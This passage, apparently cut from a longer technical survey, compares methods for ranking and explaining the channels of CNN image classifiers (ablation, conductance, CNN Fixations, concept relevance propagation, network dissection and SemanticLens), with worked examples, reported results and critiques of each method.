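Removing 4% of the layer's channels left the network almost unable to recognise ski resorts, while removing the other 96% lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. The same held across the 365 classes, with accuracy on each class averaging 53.0% after its top 20 channels were removed. This is much stronger evidence of importance than APPLE's object localisation score, because Bau and colleagues changed the neurons.

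But the ranking is for a class, not a single photograph. A channel that detects houses may matter for recognizing ski resorts in general but contribute nothing for a picture of an empty slope. Ranking by ablation for one photograph would take 4,224 more forward passes for all of VGG-16's convolutional channels, or 13.5 million for all of its convolutional units.

Ablation can also miss neurons that can substitute for each other. Suppose two neurons *p* and *q* both have the value 1, and the output is the smaller of 1 and *p* + *q*. Removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so each gets an importance of 0, even though removing both reduces the output to 0.

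### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed a measure that avoids this problem. It builds on integrated gradients, a method that compares an image *x* with an uninformative baseline *x*′, such as a black image. One fades the baseline gradually into the image and adds up the gradients along the way. The conductance of a hidden neuron *h* is the part of this total that passes through *h*:

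$$\text{Cond}(h)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *F* is the network's output, *i* indexes the pixels, and α goes from 0 at the baseline *x*′ to 1 at the image *x*. The derivatives are evaluated at the partly faded image *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′).

Adding up (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∂*h*/∂*x*ᵢ over all pixels gives the rate at which *h* changes as the image fades in. So one can estimate the neuron's total conductance by taking many small steps from the baseline to the image, multiplying the neuron's change at each step by the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron, and adding up the products. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) derives the equivalence between total conductance and path integrated gradients. The equivalence matters in practice because Dhamdhere and colleagues found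 their implementation too slow to test on more than 100 images.

In the example with *p* and *q*, suppose both rise together from 0 to 1. Until they reach 0.5, the output equals their sum, so the gradient for each is 1. After that, the output stays at 1 and the gradient is 0. Each neuron therefore has a conductance of 0.5, and the two add up to the output of 1. In general, the conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline.

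Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the measure on a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, treating each channel as one neuron. They compared it with the activation, with the gradient times the activation, and with internal influence, which averages the gradient along the path but leaves out how much the neuron changes. They first calculated how well each measure correlated with the fall in the class score when they removed a channel. They then used each measure to select a few channels, trained a classifier on those channels to tell five classes apart, and averaged its accuracy over four sets of classes.

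| Measure | Correlation with ablation | Accuracy, 5 channels | Accuracy, 20 channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.52% | 60.45% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | 48.50% | 72.50% |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 56.94% | 84.39% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.85% | 87.79% |

The correlation of 0.07 is evidence against ranking by activation. It may slightly overstate the problem, because the test covered only the ten highest-ranked channels per image, and correlations tend to be lower over a narrow range. Gradient times activation beat conductance on the same test, but Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the test favours gradient times activation, because removing one channel at a time is much like computing a gradient. Their argument seems right, and it is also a reason not to treat the effect of removing a single channel as that channel's true importance.

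They also removed channels in order of conductance, highest first, until the network changed its answer. On average this took 3.7 of the network's 5,484 channels, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the top ten channels by internal influence changed the answer for just 5 of the images.

Leaving out the sum over pixels gives a separate conductance for each pixel, which traces a channel back to the image. One channel traced this way highlighted red regions in several photographs, and another highlighted glare. These maps depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a perfectly black pixel has *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ = 0 and gets no conductance, whatever the network does with it. A polar bear's black nose would be missing from the map, although the white fur around it could still appear.

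### Following the strongest contributors

Instead of giving every pixel a share, one can follow only the strongest connections backwards. Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *CNN Fixations*, do this in the following steps:

1. Start from the neuron for the predicted class.
2. In a fully connected layer, multiply each activation in the layer below by its weight to the chosen neuron, and keep every neuron for which the product is positive.
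3. In a convolutional layer, multiply the values in the unit's input window by the filter's weights, add up the products for each input channel, and keep only the channel with the largest total.
4. In a max-pooling layer, go to the position that held the largest value.
5. Repeat until the trace reaches the pixels.

Suppose a unit receives three values from each of two channels, and the products are 2, 3 and 1 for the first channel and 7, −4 and 1 for the second. The totals are 6 and 4, so the trace goes to the first channel, although the largest single product, 7, is in the second.

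The next step is to choose a position within the selected channel. Mopuri and colleagues considered moving to the position with the largest product, but found that staying at the same grid position gave similar results with less computation, so they did that in all their experiments.

Under this rule, only the pooling steps in VGG-16 can move the trace, and each moves it to one of the four positions that the pooled value came from. A trace from a unit in conv5_3 must therefore end inside the 16-pixel tile beneath that unit, even though the unit's theoretical receptive field is 196 pixels wide. Like upsampling, the method assumes that a unit's evidence lies beneath it, but it adds detail within the tile. Mopuri and colleagues point out that a trace can start from any neuron. However, the method keeps only one channel and one position at each convolutional step, so a trace from a single convolutional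 unit leads to one pixel rather than a patch. The published maps contain many points only because the fully connected layers pass on many units.

To test localisation, they removed isolated points, drew a box around the rest, and compared it with hand-drawn boxes on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A result counted as correct if the network's top answer was right and the boxes had an intersection over union of at least 0.5. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

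| Network | Gradient | CAM | Grad-CAM | CNN Fixations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 65.17% | 67.19% | 71.16% | 65.70% |
| VGG-16 | 61.12% | 57.20% | 56.51% | 55.22% |
| GoogLeNet | 61.31% | 60.09% | 74.26% | 57.53% |
| ResNet-101 | 57.97% | 48.34% | 64.84% | 54.31% |
| DenseNet-121 | 67.49% | 55.37% | 75.29% | 56.72% |

CNN Fixations outperformed the other methods on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet and was close to the best on AlexNet and DenseNet-121, but CAM was clearly better on ResNet-101. The CAM figures for AlexNet and VGG-16 come from modified and retrained networks, so they aren't directly comparable.

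Like APPLE's object localisation score, this tests whether a method finds the object, not whether it finds the neurons that decided the class. Mopuri and colleagues also altered photographs very slightly so that VGG-16 gave the wrong label, and in the two examples they show, the fixations stayed on the original object. They present this as robustness, but it may mean that the fixations don't depend much on the network's answer.

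### Relevance and the conservation rule

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) ranks channels and produces a separate map for each one. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) builds it on layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 method that divides the class score among the neurons of each layer in turn.

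Let *a*ᵢ be the activation of a neuron in the lower layer and *w*ᵢⱼ its weight to neuron *j* in the upper layer. Its contribution is *z*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ, and the contributions to *j* add up to *z*ⱼ. If *j* has the relevance *R*ⱼ, each lower neuron receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

The shares of *R*ⱼ add up to *R*ⱼ, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This is the conservation rule.

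In an example layer, the three inputs are 1, 2 and 1. Channel A has weights (2, 1, 0) and channel B has weights (0, 1, 4). The class score is 1.5A + 0.5B.

| Channel | Contributions of the three inputs | Activation | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 1.5 × 4 = 6 |
| B | 0, 2, 4 | 6 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 |

B is more active than A, but A has twice the relevance, 6 to B's 3. Inputs 1 and 2 each supply half of A's activation, so each receives 3 of A's 6. Input 2 supplies a third of B's activation and input 3 supplies the rest, so input 2 receives 1 of B's 3 and input 3 receives 2.

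| Relevance | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Through B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Through both | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

Ordinary relevance propagation gives only the last row, in which the contributions of the two channels have merged. CRP sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero before propagating it further back. Keeping only A gives the first row, a map of where A's contribution to this class came from. In this linear example, ablation and conductance (with a baseline of zeros) would also give A an importance of 6 and B 3. The methods differ once the network has ReLUs and pooling.

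For one photograph, the procedure starts from the chosen class score, passes relevance back to the layer of interest, ranks that layer's channels by total relevance, and runs a separate backward pass from each of the top channels. A channel's relevance is already spread over the grid positions where it contributed, so the user doesn't have to pick one, a step that APPLE's texts leave unclear.

In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, four channels in a VGG-16 responded to the buttons in a photograph of a remote control. Two of them, which represent round buttons, had positive relevance for "remote control". A third, which represents computer keyboards, had negative relevance, and the fourth had almost no relevance. For photographs of laptops, the pattern was nearly reversed. Ranking by activation would count all four channels as evidence for the predicted class.

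### Choosing and cropping reference images

A map on one photograph of a bird may show that a channel used the head, but not whether it responded to the colour, the eye or the beak. To find out, researchers since Zeiler and Fergus have usually looked at the images that activate the channel most. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images on which the channel has the most relevance.

Ranking images by how strongly they activate a channel can give very different results from ranking them by the channel's relevance to the output. For one channel in conv5_2 of VGG-16, the images with the strongest activations showed brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, while those with the highest relevance showed alligators, limousines and crocodiles. On the top alligator picture, the channel ranked second in its layer and had 5.1% of the layer's absolute relevance. On the top picture by activation,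 an ambulance, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%. The network apparently used the channel mainly to recognise reptile scales.

Relevance propagation can miss a neuron that suppresses the output, as in an example Achtibat and colleagues use to argue for the method. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂). With activations of 10 and 12, its output is 0, and both inputs get zero relevance. They conclude that such an image is not useful for describing either neuron. But removing *x*₂ would raise the output from 0 to 10, so ablation would detect its effect.

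They then narrow each reference image in two steps. First, they crop it to the theoretical receptive field of the most active or most relevant unit, which they find by passing relevance back equally to all inputs, regardless of weights. For a simple stack of convolutions, this gives the same distribution as the path counts of Luo and colleagues. Second, they compute the channel's CRP map inside the crop, blur it, and black out pixels below a threshold (40% of the map's maximum in their examples).

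In one set of images, a photograph of a field of flowers seemed to have little in common with the rest, but the crop and the map showed that the channel had responded to orange pots near the bottom left corner. In another set, a bird with a bright red spot on its head had been selected for the stripes on its breast. Achtibat and colleagues admit that the red spot misled them too.

### How well the explanations worked

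Achtibat and colleagues' main evaluation was a study with 25 participants per method, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They trained two VGG-16 networks, one of which learned to use a black border around the image. Participants saw explanations and had to decide whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
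| CRP with reference images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

CRP had a large advantage, even though participants rated its explanations the least clear. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, but did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Participants in the study knew which flaw to look for, which is rare in practice. They also saw CRP's maps and reference images together, so the result doesn't show how much either contributed. A border is also easy to locate, so the test provides little evidence about whether the maps can separate an eye from the fur around it.

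### Objections to relevance rules

Sixt and colleagues, whose randomisation tests included several forms of relevance propagation, attribute the failures to convergence, meaning that after enough layers the maps are nearly the same wherever the relevance started. For example, suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other neuron in that lower layer. Relevance that starts entirely on the left is split 60/40 between left and right after one layer, 52/48 after two and 50.4/49.6 after three. Relevance that starts entirely on the right is split 49.6/50.4 after three layers, which is almost the same.

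The problem arises with rules that pass back only positive shares, as in this example. Sixt and colleagues note that methods based on the ordinary gradient, or on treating the network as a black box, do not converge. The objection therefore does not apply to conductance or ablation.

The basic rule in CRP keeps negative contributions, so it need not converge, but it can inflate relevance when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron's two inputs contribute 10 and −9, which add up to 1, a relevance of 6 becomes 60 for one input and −54 for the other. To get stable maps, Achtibat and colleagues combine modified rules, using different ones in different parts of the network. Whether a particular CRP map converges depends on that combination.

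For hidden neurons, the objection applies more to tracing than to ranking, because relevance passes through only a few layers from the class score to conv5_3 but many more from there to the pixels. In the published examples, different channels get different maps, such as dots on a bird's torso and stripes on its wings. Part of that difference must come from where each channel was active, and that part would remain even if the rule erased all other information. Mahendran and Vedaldi's neuron swap would be a good way to check whether the maps still differ when they start from two channels active at the same position.

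Sixt and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Kindermans and colleagues that relevance propagation gives incorrect explanations even for linear models when the input contains noise. Suppose the first input is a signal of 3 plus noise of 5, the second is the noise alone, and the model subtracts the second from the first. The output is 8 − 5 = 3. The rule assigns the first input a relevance of 8 and the second −5, although the second contains no signal.

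*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) replies to such objections by arguing that these maps represent the input information used in the decision and should not be read as scores of the inputs. On that reading, marking the second input is correct, because the model uses it to cancel the noise. This is a reasonable defence of using the maps to find patches, but it gives less support to CRP's ranking, which needs relevance to be a score. It also doesn't fully answer the randomisation tests, since a map that hardly changes with the weights can't show which information those weights use.

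Achtibat and colleagues defend the ranking on other grounds, citing studies that used relevance inside a network to decide which parts to remove or store less precisely. They consider these studies evidence that relevance is faithful for hidden neurons. This is closer to an ablation test than any argument from how a map looks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many failures of attribution methods to choices that researchers leave unstated, and researchers using CRP clearly need to report their choice of rules.

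### Labels without hand-cropped examples

APPLE's patch classifier needed hundreds of hand-cropped examples for every kind of object. Bau and colleagues avoided this with network dissection, which uses an existing program for outlining objects. For each channel, they upsampled the feature map, marked the places where its values were in the top 1%, and compared these with the outlines of 1,825 concepts. They labelled the channel with the concept that had the highest intersection over union. In conv5_3, they found channels that matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours with an intersection over union of at least 4%.

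The labels require little overlap, but they can still predict behaviour. The channel labelled "airplane" had an intersection over union of only 9.0%. Bau and colleagues used its peak activation alone to separate aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet, which the network had not trained on, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, removed the need for outlines as well. They use a model of the same type as CLIP, which has learned from captioned pictures to turn images and text into vectors, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar vectors. SemanticLens labels a channel as follows:

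1. Find the images that activate the channel most strongly. About 30 are enough for a stable result on ImageNet.
2. Compute a CRP map for each image and crop away the parts where relevance is below 1% of the maximum.
3. Turn each crop into a vector and average the vectors.
4. Compare the average with the vector for each possible label, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
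5. Assign the closest label, unless it is no closer than an empty label.

Users can now add a label by typing a word. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues found over a hundred neurons related to dogs, but none for the Angus and Hereford breeds of cattle. The method can also leave a channel unlabelled, which is useful for finding unexpected features. Manual inspection of the channels that mattered to "ox" but matched no expected label showed that some responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people.

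They tested these findings by generating pictures that contained the suspicious features but no ox. When the generated pictures had only one of these features, a photo of a real ox got a higher ox score than a generated picture in over 98% of random pairs. When the pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, this fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them. This is good evidence that the labels had identified features that really influence the ox score.

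However, a channel's label describes its general behavior and may be wrong for a particular photograph. If a channel responds to both cars and reptiles, an average over 30 images could give it either label, or something in between. Dreyer and colleagues measure how mixed a channel is by splitting its examples into two groups and measuring the distance between their average vectors. They report that VGG-16 has several channels with multiple roles, which makes it harder to label than wider, more accurate networks. APPLE labelled the patch from the photograph itself, and using both kinds of label would be a sensible safeguard.

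The 1% threshold is also very low. If relevance fell off like the average gradient of conv5_3 in VGG-16, with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, a box that kept everything above 1% of the maximum would be 194 pixels wide, nearly the full theoretical receptive field of 196. At the 40% threshold that Achtibat and colleagues use for masking, the box would be 87 pixels wide. Relevance on a single image may be more concentrated than this, but a low threshold will often leave a lot of background in the crop.

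These studies don't establish whether cropping improves the labels, which is a separate question from whether the labels are useful. Dreyer and colleagues crop images because a concept may fill only a small part of one, but they use cropped examples in the labelling results above, so those results can't show what cropping adds. Achtibat and colleagues compare whole images with cropped and masked ones, but only by eye and for a few channels. Dalal and colleagues' 2026 results don't settle the question either, because they did not trace their patches from neurons. A direct test would label every channel once from whole images and once from crops, then check which label better predicts the channel's activation on new photographs.
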